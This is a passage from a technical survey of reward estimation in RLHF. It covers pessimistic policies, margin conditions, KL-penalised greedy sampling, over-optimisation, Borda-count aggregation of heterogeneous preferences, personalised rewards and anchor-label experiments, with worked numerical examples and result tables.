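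Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses. Responses A1 and A2 share a feature worth −1, and A1 and A4 share a feature worth 0.1, so the true rewards are −0.9 for A1, −1 for A2, 0 for A3 and 0.1 for A4. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A1 and A2, and one is between A2 and A3.

Only that one comparison gives any information about the costly feature. The judge prefers A2 with probability 26.9%. When that happens, the likelihood increases with the feature's weight, so the estimated weight is as large as the limit on the weight vector's length allows, about 1.36 for large n. A1 then gets the highest score, although it is 1 worse than A4. So as n grows, the expected regret approaches 0.27 instead of zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The error in the covariance norm still shrinks as the basic bound guarantees, and is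 only about 0.01 at n = 100,000.

Their remedy is pessimism, which scores a policy by the lowest value that any plausible weight vector gives it. Let w be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector v, and let f be the bound on the estimation error. The pessimistic value is

w·θ̂ − f · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w).

In this example, f is about 26.3/√n with the explicit constants of the basic bound and a failure probability of 5%. The table uses n = 100,000 and the features of A3 as v, and assumes that A2 won its single comparison against A3.

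| Response | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 26.3 | −24.8 |
| A2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 26.3 | −24.9 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

The pessimistic policy picks A4, although nobody ever compared A4 with anything. A4 differs from A3 by the same feature that separates A1 from A2, and judges compared those two 99,999 times. For linear rewards, coverage therefore concerns directions in feature space and not individual responses. (The formula leaves out the limit on the length of the weight vector. With it, the scores of A1 and A2 would be about −1.4 and −1.5, and the choice would be the same.)

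Caution can also cause a loss. With fewer than about 69,000 comparisons, the penalty on A4 exceeds 0.1, so the policy selects A3 instead and loses 0.1.

The general theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most

2f · √(w*ᵀΣ⁻¹w*),

where w* is the vector w for the best policy. To prove it, one splits the regret into three differences. The pessimistic value of the chosen policy is at most its true value, by construction. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so the best policy's is no higher. What remains is the gap between the true and the pessimistic value of the best policy. The coverage of the chosen policy has dropped out, so the data need to cover only good behaviour, and not every kind of response that a faulty reward might favour. Any other policy can take the place of the best one, which makes pessimism competitive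 with every policy that the data cover well.

Zhu and colleagues also show that if the coverage factor can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of Λ·√(d/n). This lower bound matches their upper bound in n, d and Λ.

The reference vector v matters because features that depend only on the prompt are absent from Σ but still present in a policy's average feature vector. Without v, the penalty for such features can be infinite. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Setting it to the average feature vector of a reference policy on the same prompts would cancel the prompt-only features exactly.

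### When most prompts have a clear winner

An imperfect reward can still pick the right response if the best one is far ahead of the rest. The margin condition of Luo and colleagues limits how often the best response is only slightly ahead. It requires that, on at most a share c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts, the probability of preferring the best response to any other is no more than 1/2 + t, for some α between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer prompts with a small margin. In the Bradley–Terry model, a bound of the same form then holds for the share of prompts with a small reward gap.

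In one of their examples, each prompt has two responses, and the probability that the better one is preferred is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This gives α = 1/2 and c = 2. The ordinary case is α = 1/2, since it results whenever small gaps are neither unusually common nor unusually rare.

Without the condition, Luo and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times the squared error ‖r̂ − r*‖² raised to the power 1/3. With the condition, the exponent rises to 1/(3−2α), which approaches 1 as α approaches 1. The bound applies to any estimator because the proof doesn't depend on how r̂ was obtained.

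The √2 inequality already gives the power 1/2 with no margin condition at all. It also improves the result with a margin, through an argument that Audibert and Tsybakov made standard for classifiers. Write E(x) for the error at prompt x and E for the overall norm. The policy loses nothing unless it picks a wrong response, and then the gap between the best two responses is at most √2·E(x). Now split the prompts at some gap t:

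- Where the gap is at most t, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the contribution to the regret by √2·E times the square root of the share of such prompts, which is of order E·t^(α/(2(1−α))).
- Where the gap exceeds t, a mistake requires √2·E(x) > t, so √2·E(x) is less than 2E(x)²/t, and the total contribution is at most 2E²/t.

Choosing t to balance the two gives a regret of order (E²)^(1/(2−α)). Neither this power nor the power 1/2 appears in the paper. The paper's proof is looser because it counts the full reward range as lost whenever the error exceeds the threshold, even though a small error can cause only a small loss. The last two columns of the table use the paper's squared-error rate for smoothness 2 and ten inputs, n^(−1/7).

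| α | Power in the paper | Power from the split | Data to halve the regret bound, paper | Data to halve it, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.1 million times | 16,000 times |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 16,000 times | 1,400 times |
| 0.9 | 5/6 | 10/11 | 340 times | 210 times |
| close to 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 times | 128 times |

(The printed proof also assumes that wherever the best two responses are close, the loss is small. That holds for two responses, but with three or more the policy might pick the third. Treating large and small errors separately repairs the step without changing the power.)

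The condition suits a short list of distinct options better than free text. In free text, most good answers have a paraphrase that is almost as good, so the gap between the best two is tiny at nearly every prompt and α is close to 0. This happens even though choosing the paraphrase loses almost no reward. For the condition to be informative about a language model, one would have to treat near-equivalent answers as one response.

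### The label-noise experiment

To test how clear preferences affect regret, Luo and colleagues reuse their simulation with the network fixed at depth 4 and width 64. In a share m of the training and validation records, they replace the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They vary m from 10% to 80% and measure regret on clean test data. As m increases, regret rises and varies more between runs, under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

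This is good evidence that ambiguous labels hurt, but it doesn't test the margin condition. The true rewards are the same at every noise level, so the gaps between responses and α don't change either. The noise changes how informative the labels are about the rewards. The corrupted probabilities average 0.5, so a preference of 73.1% looks like 54.6% when m = 0.8. That is a fifth as far from 50%, so detecting which response is better takes about 25 times as many labels.

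Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. Filtering would help in their simulation because the ambiguous records there are corrupted. In real data, judges can also disagree about a pair because the two responses are about equally good, and under the linear theory such pairs carry the most information about the reward. A filter would have to distinguish these pairs from corrupted records.

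### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers rarely let the policy maximise the estimated reward outright. They usually subtract a penalty, and choose the policy that maximises

average estimated reward − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a reference policy, typically the language model before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(η·r̂(x, y)). A small η keeps the policy close to the reference. Zhu and colleagues see such penalties as a practical substitute for their pessimistic score, which one can't compute directly for a neural network.

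Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the penalty makes explicit pessimism unnecessary for a certain kind of regret. "Greedy" means using the fitted reward with the penalty but without correcting for uncertainty. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference. So if the data came from the reference, the policy cannot move far from the data.

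They measure regret by the penalised objective, so the benchmark is the policy that would be optimal with the true reward and the same penalty. This regret depends on the square of the error. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes it as the divergence of the fitted policy from the benchmark, divided by η. Following the policy as the reward moves in a straight line from the truth to the estimate, one can express that divergence through the variance of the error e along the way. The bounded ratio then gives

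penalised regret ≤ (η/2) · e^η · Var(e),

with the variance taken over responses from the reference. For example, let two responses be equally likely under the reference, with η = 1, a true gap of 0.5 and an estimated gap of 0.7. The fitted policy gives the better response 66.8% of the time instead of 62.2%. It loses 0.0045, although the error in the gap is 0.2. Halving the error would cut the loss to about a quarter.

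Since the squared error of maximum likelihood shrinks like 1/n for a finite set of candidates, so does the penalised regret. For a fixed dataset, the theorem of Wu and colleagues guarantees a regret of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference. (They define C with the empirical frequencies in the dataset, which makes it infinite if any possible response is missing. The frequencies of the process that generated the data are presumably what they intend.) The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the fit is exact.

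With a million candidates, C = 1, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula requires about 200,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 3 billion for η = 5. Combining the variance inequality above with the earlier bound for a finite class lowers these numbers to 59,000 and 16 million. As a benchmark for both results, the reference policy, with no training, has a penalised regret of at most η/8, or 0.125 for η = 1.

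In the online version, each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference and then refits the reward. The total penalised regret over T rounds is at most of order e^η · D · log(NT/δ), where D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new comparisons can still separate candidates that agree on the old ones. Wu and colleagues describe this bound as logarithmic in T, but by their definition D itself grows like log T even for two candidates whose predictions always differ by the same amount, so (log T)² is the safer reading. Even (log T)² grows far more slowly than the √T rate in earlier work on general preferences. In their simulations with six responses and η = 1, greedy sampling has only slightly higher total regret than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

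These results do not bound the ordinary regret, because staying near the reference lowers the benchmark's reward. If the best responses have probability q under the reference, the benchmark's shortfall in true reward can be as large as log(1/q)/η. Raising η reduces this shortfall but increases the statistical error exponentially. With the bound of Wu and colleagues, the best tradeoff is to set η near ½·log n, and the guaranteed ordinary regret then falls only like 1/log n.

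Kang notes that DPO and reward fitting return the same policy if the policies DPO can represent are exactly those of the form π₀·exp(η·r) for the candidate rewards r, and both methods optimise exactly. The same results then apply to DPO. Otherwise the two methods estimate different things. When a simple reward induces a policy that takes many parameters to represent, a separate reward model has fewer quantities to estimate from the labels. It can also score responses that no judge has seen, which can help or hurt.

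### Getting the top response right

Kang studies how fast the same procedures learn which response is best, again measuring the regret of the top-scored response. The labels still come from the randomised policy. For a fixed dataset, the expected regret falls exponentially in n, so reaching ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Online, the total expected regret stays below a constant however long the process runs.

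Exponential rates are natural when there is a gap. If judges prefer the better of two responses with probability 0.731, a majority of 100 judgements picks the wrong one with probability below 0.00003, by Hoeffding's inequality. Summing this bound over all sample sizes from zero gives a total regret below 10. For a true gap of 0.1, the same sum is about 80, and it grows in inverse proportion as the gap shrinks.

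The proof extends this to many responses in three steps. Under the assumptions, a candidate reward has either zero regret or regret above a fixed positive amount. If its regret is positive, its expected log-loss exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount. The chances that such a candidate fits n labels best fall exponentially with n, so their sum over n is finite. Because the ratio to the reference is bounded, every online round contributes enough information.

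One of the assumptions is much stronger than it looks. At almost every prompt, the best response must beat all others by a fixed margin, under every reward function in the fitted class as well as the true one. A linear class that includes the zero weight vector violates this, because that vector makes all responses tie. So does any class that contains two rewards that rank different responses highest on a noticeable share of prompts, along with all their mixtures, because some mixture comes arbitrarily close to a tie on many prompts. The theorem therefore fits a finite list of well-separated candidate reward functions, but doesn't cover the usual linear models or networks whose weights can vary continuously down to zero. Kang presents the margin as a reasonable restriction for discrete text because people may not notice smaller differences, but discrete responses don't guarantee that the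 candidate reward functions are well separated.

### Over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues observed that optimising a policy against a fitted reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Zhu and colleagues cite this pattern, called over-optimisation, as the practical counterpart of their four-response example.

A small calculation reproduces it. Suppose the true rewards of responses from the reference follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimates are exact except for one response in 10,000. Those rare responses have a true reward of −2 and an estimate of 8. The root-mean-square error is 0.1, and among 5,000 comparisons of pairs from the reference one would expect a single pair with such a response in it. Weakening the penalty, which means raising η, has the following effect:

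| η | Divergence from the reference | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.54 |
| 1.25 | 4.32 | 4.64 | −0.38 |
| 1.5 | 7.49 | 6.97 | −1.44 |

The estimated reward rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the problem. The rare responses make up 15% of the policy's output at η = 1 and 84% at η = 1.5.

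If every response instead has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the root-mean-square error is the same as before, but the true reward equals η at every penalty strength and never starts to fall. Whether over-optimisation occurs depends on the largest errors and where they lie, which an average squared error doesn't describe.

The amount of data needed for a given divergence budget depends on how the reward errors are distributed. Suppose individual errors can reach 10 and the policy's average overestimate must stay below 1. In the worst case, a divergence budget of 1 requires a root-mean-square error below 0.013, and a budget of 2 requires one below 0.00009. At the linear rate, raising the budget from 1 to 2 takes about 22,000 times as many comparisons. If the errors are normal with standard deviation ε, the overestimate is at most ε·√(2·budget),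 so a standard deviation of 0.5 is small enough for a budget of 2. A bound on the largest error would give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the divergence budget, because the regret of the top-scored response is at most twice that error.

### Subtracting a variance from the reward

A common way to make a policy more careful is to replace the reward by its mean minus a multiple of its variance. The formula follows from a standard model of risk aversion. If a response has an uncertain value V and the developer's utility is −exp(−κV) for some κ > 0, a normal V with mean r and variance v has the same expected utility as a certain value of

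r − (κ/2) · v.

A softer version of pessimism gives the same expression. In this version, an opponent can lower the reward from r to any r′, but a penalty of (r′ − r)²/(2κv) is added to the result. The opponent minimizes the sum of r′ and the penalty by choosing r′ = r − κv, which makes the sum r − κv/2. The score of Zhu and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead, because their opponent can choose any reward within a fixed region without penalty.

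The derivation holds for any source of uncertainty, but the source affects how the policy behaves. To protect against over-optimisation, v must be the sampling variance of the estimated reward, which is large where comparisons are scarce. Penalising the spread of people's values instead makes the policy avoid answers that some people would strongly dislike.

Penalising uncertainty in the estimated reward and penalising the spread in people's ratings can lead the policy to choose different responses. When A2 wins its only comparison with A3, the large-sample formula gives the estimated gap between them a sampling variance of about 6.2. With κ = 1 and A3 as the reference point, the penalised scores of A1 and A2 fall to −1.6 and −1.7, while A4 keeps almost all of its 0.1 and ranks first. If people are equally divided over all four responses, penalising that spread lowers every score by the same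 amount, and the policy still picks A1. If half the readers love a joke and half find it tasteless, thousands of ratings will establish its average reward precisely, so only a penalty on the spread will lower its score noticeably.

When a policy answers prompts from a thousand users, differences in individual taste largely average out, but a sampling error in one feature's weight affects every response with that feature. Zhu and colleagues therefore apply their penalty to the average feature vector of the whole policy. Adding up separate variances for each response would treat the shared error as independent across responses.

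A penalty on the spread also depends on the unit of reward, which comparisons do not determine. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by c turns r − (κ/2)s² into c·r − (κ/2)c²·s², which can reverse a ranking. Fixing the unit is not always enough, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed. A developer who wants to penalize spread therefore needs anchor labels or some other information about single responses.

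## What the estimate means when people disagree, and what experiments find

The guarantees so far assume that some reward function in the fitted class reproduces the true preference probabilities. When none does, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, but to a different target. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines this target as the parameter θ̄ that minimises the expected loss. With the log-loss, θ̄ gives the model whose predicted preference probabilities have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, averaged over the kinds of pair in the data. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to θ̄ without reducing this divergence.

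If the judges have different rewards, there may be no single true reward for the estimate to approach. The question is then which combination of their rewards the fitted function represents.

### The fitted reward ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answer this for raters who differ in ways that the data don't record. Let p(a, c) be the share of all judgements between responses a and c that favour a. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over random responses c to the same prompt, taking p(a, a) to be ½. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

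Suppose the Bradley–Terry model has one free score r(a) per response, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from a distribution D. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for every a,

Σ_c D(c)·σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c D(c)·p(a, c).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), the same function for every response, so a response gets a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

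*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses and two equally common types of rater, each following the Bradley–Terry model. The last two columns below are calculated assuming that every response is equally likely to enter a comparison, and the fitted reward of response 3 is set to zero.

| Response | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Average | Lowest | Borda count | Fitted reward |
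| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.524 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.468 | 0 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward, but the fitted model ranks response 1 first. Response 2 wins 50.2% of judgements against response 1 and 52.0% against response 3, and the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair, so the model's ranking isn't due to a majority overruling an intense minority. Response 1 ranks first because it beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, in 57.5% of judgements. The strength of type B's preference for response 2 has little effect on the fit, because a preference probability can't rise above 1 however large the gap in reward is.

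The result also depends on how often the developer samples each response. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, the fitted model ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 makes up less than 3.7% of the sample, and below it otherwise. Unlimited data would not remove this dependence. Shirali and colleagues find the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With rewards estimated for each political group, "not too likely" has the highest Borda count and "not at all likely" has the highest average reward. The Borda winner changes with a modest shift in how often each answer appears as the alternative.

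Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if each response's deviations from its average are independent and have the same distribution for all responses, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The result doesn't cover a comparison between a joke that divides its readers and a plain answer that doesn't, because the joke's utility varies more from reader to reader.

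### When the pooled labels fit perfectly

In the three-response example, the fitted model's predictions are wrong by 1.9 percentage points on every pair. About 900 judgements of each pair would be enough to detect this. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, no number of pairwise judgements would reveal a problem. It has three equally common types of reader, who rate summaries of different lengths:

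| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary wins 50.3% of judgements against either of the others, and the short and long summaries tie. A Bradley–Terry model that scores the medium summary 0.013 above the other two reproduces these probabilities exactly. The model would pass a goodness-of-fit test, and every finite-sample guarantee for it would apply to the pooled labels. But the summary it scores highest has the lowest average reward.

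Both papers prove more generally that no algorithm can always determine even the ranking by average reward from comparisons without information about the raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) criticise the reliance on binary comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, whose subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". The example of the three summaries shows why a third option can help. If readers pick the best of all three by the Plackett–Luce model, the medium summary wins 22% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 34%. About a hundred such choices would be enough to detect the difference.

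Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same rater to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. They then correct the preference probability with the next term of a Taylor expansion:

σ(average gap) + ½·σ″(average gap)·(variance of the gap).

The true probability that people prefer the medium summary to the short one is 0.503. The average gap alone gives 0.417, and the correction raises this to 0.489. The correction fails when people disagree more strongly. For responses 1 and 2 in the first example, it gives 1.25, which is too large to be a probability.

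If one rater of each type labels every pair, the method of Shirali and colleagues can train a policy directly towards the highest average reward, but it has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that no loss for direct training can use those pairs and still converge to the right policy. In the first example, raters of types A and B would agree on responses 1 and 2 less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the data would be discarded. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

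### A more precise estimate of the wrong target

Ye and colleagues accept that the preference model is false and try to estimate θ̄ more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model of preferences. From the usual loss, it then subtracts the loss expected under the auxiliary model on the observed pairs, and adds the loss expected under that model on fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the observed pairs also came from that policy, these two terms cancel on average, so the target is still θ̄.

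The terms remove the noise caused by which pairs happen to be sampled. A false model errs in different directions on different pairs, so a chance excess of one kind of pair moves the estimate. In the cycle of 70% preferences, the fitted model predicts 50% on every pair. The mean squared residual is 0.25, of which 0.21 is label noise and 0.04 is the squared error of the prediction. A perfect auxiliary model would remove the 0.04 and so reduce the variance of the estimate by 16%, but it would not improve the predictions. In the example with two types of rater, where the errors are only 1.9 percentage points, the variance would fall by 0.14%.

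The paper's theorem on regret has the same structure. Expected regret is the regret of the policy that θ̄ induces, plus a term proportional to the variance of the estimate, plus a remainder of order n^(−3/2). VRPO reduces only the variance term. The formula leaves out any effect of the estimate's bias, which, like the variance, is of order 1/n. Omitting it is justified if θ̄ is a stationary point of the expected true reward, but θ̄ generally isn't one when the model is false.

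The experimental gains are much larger than these calculations suggest. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's between 78% and 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. The improvement was modest on summaries of Reddit posts. VRPO also beat DPO on film reviews with simulated Bradley–Terry labels, where the theory predicts no advantage. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO fitted the preferences poorly there.

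Variance reduction is probably not the whole explanation, then. VRPO also trains on fresh responses labelled by the auxiliary model, which gives it information that ordinary DPO doesn't get. A DPO baseline trained on the same extra labels would separate the two effects.

### A reward for each person

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate reward for each of N people from m comparisons per person. The reward of person i is θᵢ·ψ(φ), where φ is a list of d features and ψ turns it into k numbers, with k much smaller than d. Everyone shares ψ, but each person has their own k weights, θᵢ.

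For a linear ψ, and leaving out logarithms and constants for coverage and curvature, the squared regret of each person's pessimistic policy is at most of order

k²·(1 + d/N)/m + k/m.

The first term comes from learning ψ from everybody's comparisons, and the second from learning one person's weights. Fitting each person separately would give d/m instead. PRISM has 1,500 people with about 28 comparisons each. At that size, assuming 4,096 features and k = 8, separate fits give 146 and the shared representation gives about 9. That is much lower, but a squared regret of 9 is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

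Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the regret, of order √(k/m) times a coverage factor. Recruiting more people can't reduce it, because their comparisons carry no information about one particular person's weights. For k = 8 and m = 28, √(k/m) is 0.53. The upper bound requires that people's weights vary in all k directions, because otherwise the data can't fully determine ψ.

The omitted curvature constants are large. The paper states that its constants κ and η are equal for the Bradley–Terry model, but its own definitions give κ = 1/η. With the correct value, the part of the regret bound that comes from learning ψ contains the factor 1/γ², which is about 23,000 if the largest reward gap is 5.

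A less demanding option is to divide people into K groups and train one policy per group. With more groups, the members of each group are more alike, but there is more to estimate. The proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to groups, and the resulting regret bound falls only as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of comparisons per person, down to a floor set by the differences within groups. Halving the part above the floor takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person.

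To train a single policy for everyone, one can first estimate the individual rewards and then combine them. Park and colleagues use

(1/α)·log( average of exp(α·rᵢ) ).

As α tends to 0, this becomes the average reward, and as α tends to −∞, it becomes the lowest reward. The regret bound has nearly the same form as the one for personal rewards, with a constant that depends on α. The choice of α can matter more than the statistical error. In the example with types A and B, response 2 has the highest average reward and response 3 has the highest minimum reward, while response 1 ranks highest under an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

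Comparisons also don't determine the additive constant in each person's rewards. Adding 5 to all of type A's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, but it makes response 2 the winner when responses are ranked by their lowest reward. Ranking by average reward avoids this problem because adding a constant to one person's rewards shifts every response's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a combination of individual rewards gives the same ranking for all rewards consistent with the preferences only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

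Even the average depends on a convention about units. The Bradley–Terry model measures each person's reward relative to that person's own noise, so someone who judges consistently gets wider gaps and more influence. (The rater-reliability model of Liu, Lu and Sun would attribute those wider gaps to reliability.)

People who know how the developer will combine their answers may also have a reason to misreport them. In an example from Park and colleagues, every judge states the probability that the first of two answers is better. The rule takes the lowest support any judge gives each answer, then rescales the two values to sum to 100%. All judges but one say 20%, and the last believes 60%. If the last judge reports honestly, the combined value for the first answer is 33%, but if that judge claims 87%, it is about 60%. Park and colleagues prove that charging judges for the effect of their reports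 on others removes this incentive.

### What an estimated variance can detect

A developer who doesn't know the raters' types could still try to find the responses on which they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained Gaussian reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which half the labels record which response is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. They didn't include the criterion for each label in the models' input. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

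An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The Gaussian model's mean did slightly worse, at 30.5%, but ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their estimated values lowered the rate to 20.3%. With a more flexible distribution, the same change lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed between 66% and 69%. The estimated variance therefore contained useful information about conflicting criteria, even though comparisons of two responses per prompt don't identify the variance.

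They also report the share of variation in value that the estimated means explain. For the Gaussian model, it is 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. It makes sense that the share is lowest on the combined data, but the data don't determine these numbers, since the share depends on the free constant at each prompt.

### Where the anchor labels come from

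Anchor labels are meant to remove this ambiguity, and Fang and colleagues prove that they do if each label records whether a draw from the distribution of human values exceeds a threshold. None of the four preference datasets has such labels, so Fang and colleagues construct them from scores. Some scores come from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters. Others come from two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rate each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training-data scores.

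The mean and variance in the theorem then describe the scorer, not a human population. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Suppose people's values for a joke have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1. About 31% of human anchor labels would put the joke below both thresholds, 38% between them and 31% above both. A scorer that rates the joke as average would put it between the thresholds every time, and the anchor loss would push the estimated standard deviation towards zero.

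In practice the estimated spread stays above zero, because responses with similar features can get different scores. But it measures how hard the score is to predict from the features, which may be unrelated to disagreement between people. The comparisons bring the model back towards human votes, but with two responses per prompt they can't determine the spread.

Results that use a score also depend on the conventions behind it. If Skywork's developers fitted their model to comparisons, as is usual, the level of its scores at each prompt is partly arbitrary, so whether an answer passes a threshold shared by all prompts is partly arbitrary too. The DeepSeek scores avoid this problem but depend on a weighted sum in which safety counts for 10%. An answer that gets 1 for safety and 10 for everything else totals 9.1, more than an answer that gets 9 for everything.

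A developer could test the model's estimates directly with human anchor labels, by asking many people to rate the same few hundred responses as bad, normal or good and comparing the spread of their ratings with the estimates.

Discarding tied votes can also affect the results of a study of disagreement. Fang and colleagues discard pairs on which the votes split evenly. If 60% of people prefer one response and four people vote on each pair, that response's average vote share among the remaining pairs is 65%, which raises the apparent reward gap from 0.41 to 0.63.

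### Results on two benchmarks

Fang and colleagues train reward models from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They test the reward models on RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse response, and on PPE-P, which measures agreement with human preferences. The table compares the Bradley–Terry model (BT) with the model that uses DeepSeek-Flash anchors.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench, BT | RewardBench, anchored | PPE-P, BT | PPE-P, anchored |
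| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 80.4% | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 83.1% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 72.7% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 87.6% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 71.5% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 83.8% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.3% | 57.5% | 58.4% |

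Across these eight rows, the anchors add an average of 5 percentage points on RewardBench and only 0.2 on PPE-P. The largest RewardBench gains are on MultiPref, the smallest dataset, where the 1B baseline does worse than chance. The results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of half a point are hard to judge.

The least favourable case is MultiPref with the 3B model. The Skywork anchors raise accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 82.1%, the best result there. But on PPE-P, two anchored models score 58.2% and 56.3%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. A partial explanation is that the scorers DeepSeek-Flash and DeepSeek-Pro themselves score 57.6% and 59.3% on PPE-P, so their labels could do little to improve a model that already reached 59.3%.

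Skywork is a much stronger scorer, with 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P. A developer who can run it would get a more accurate ranking from Skywork itself than from the 3B models trained with its labels on MultiPref or HelpSteer3, which reach 82.1% and 82.7% on RewardBench. The case for combining the two kinds of label is stronger with DeepSeek-Flash, because the anchored model scores higher than DeepSeek-Flash itself on PPE-P in six of the eight rows.

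On PPE-P, calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual preferences) improves more consistently than accuracy. A model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log-loss of 0.693. The 3B Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer3 does worse, with scores of 0.267 and 0.862. DeepSeek-Flash anchors improve these to 0.246 and 0.742, which is slightly better than always predicting 50% on Brier score but still worse on log-loss.

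Vote shares also have a large effect on calibration. On PersonalLLM, replacing them with the majority's choice leaves the 3B Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on PPE-P almost unchanged (59.2% to 59.5%) but raises its log-loss from 0.729 to 1.251. The majority label makes a narrow split look unanimous, and the model becomes overconfident.

### Results for policies

Fang and colleagues also use their 3B reward models, trained on MultiPref, to improve the responses of a small Llama model. In best-of-N selection, the Llama model generates up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model picks one. They also train the Llama model against the reward model on 20,000 samples, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores that a separate model, UltraRM-13b, gives the results are treated as the "gold" reward.

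In best-of-N selection, all the anchored models beat the baselines, and the one with Skywork anchors does best. Selecting by a low quantile of the estimated value gives higher gold scores than selecting by a high one, so the estimated variance helps avoid responses that UltraRM rates poorly. With PPO, the anchored models perform well throughout training. The Gaussian model without anchors and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels deteriorate quickly, which the paper attributes to over-optimisation of the estimated reward.

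This is better evidence about alignment than a benchmark score, because it tests the reward on responses the policy produces. But UltraRM is also a reward model fitted to preference data, with errors and an implicit way of combining people's preferences. It gives each response a single number, so a high gold score can't show that the policy avoids answers that divide people. The anchored models may also have an advantage because their anchor labels come from systems whose judgements resemble UltraRM's.

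### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

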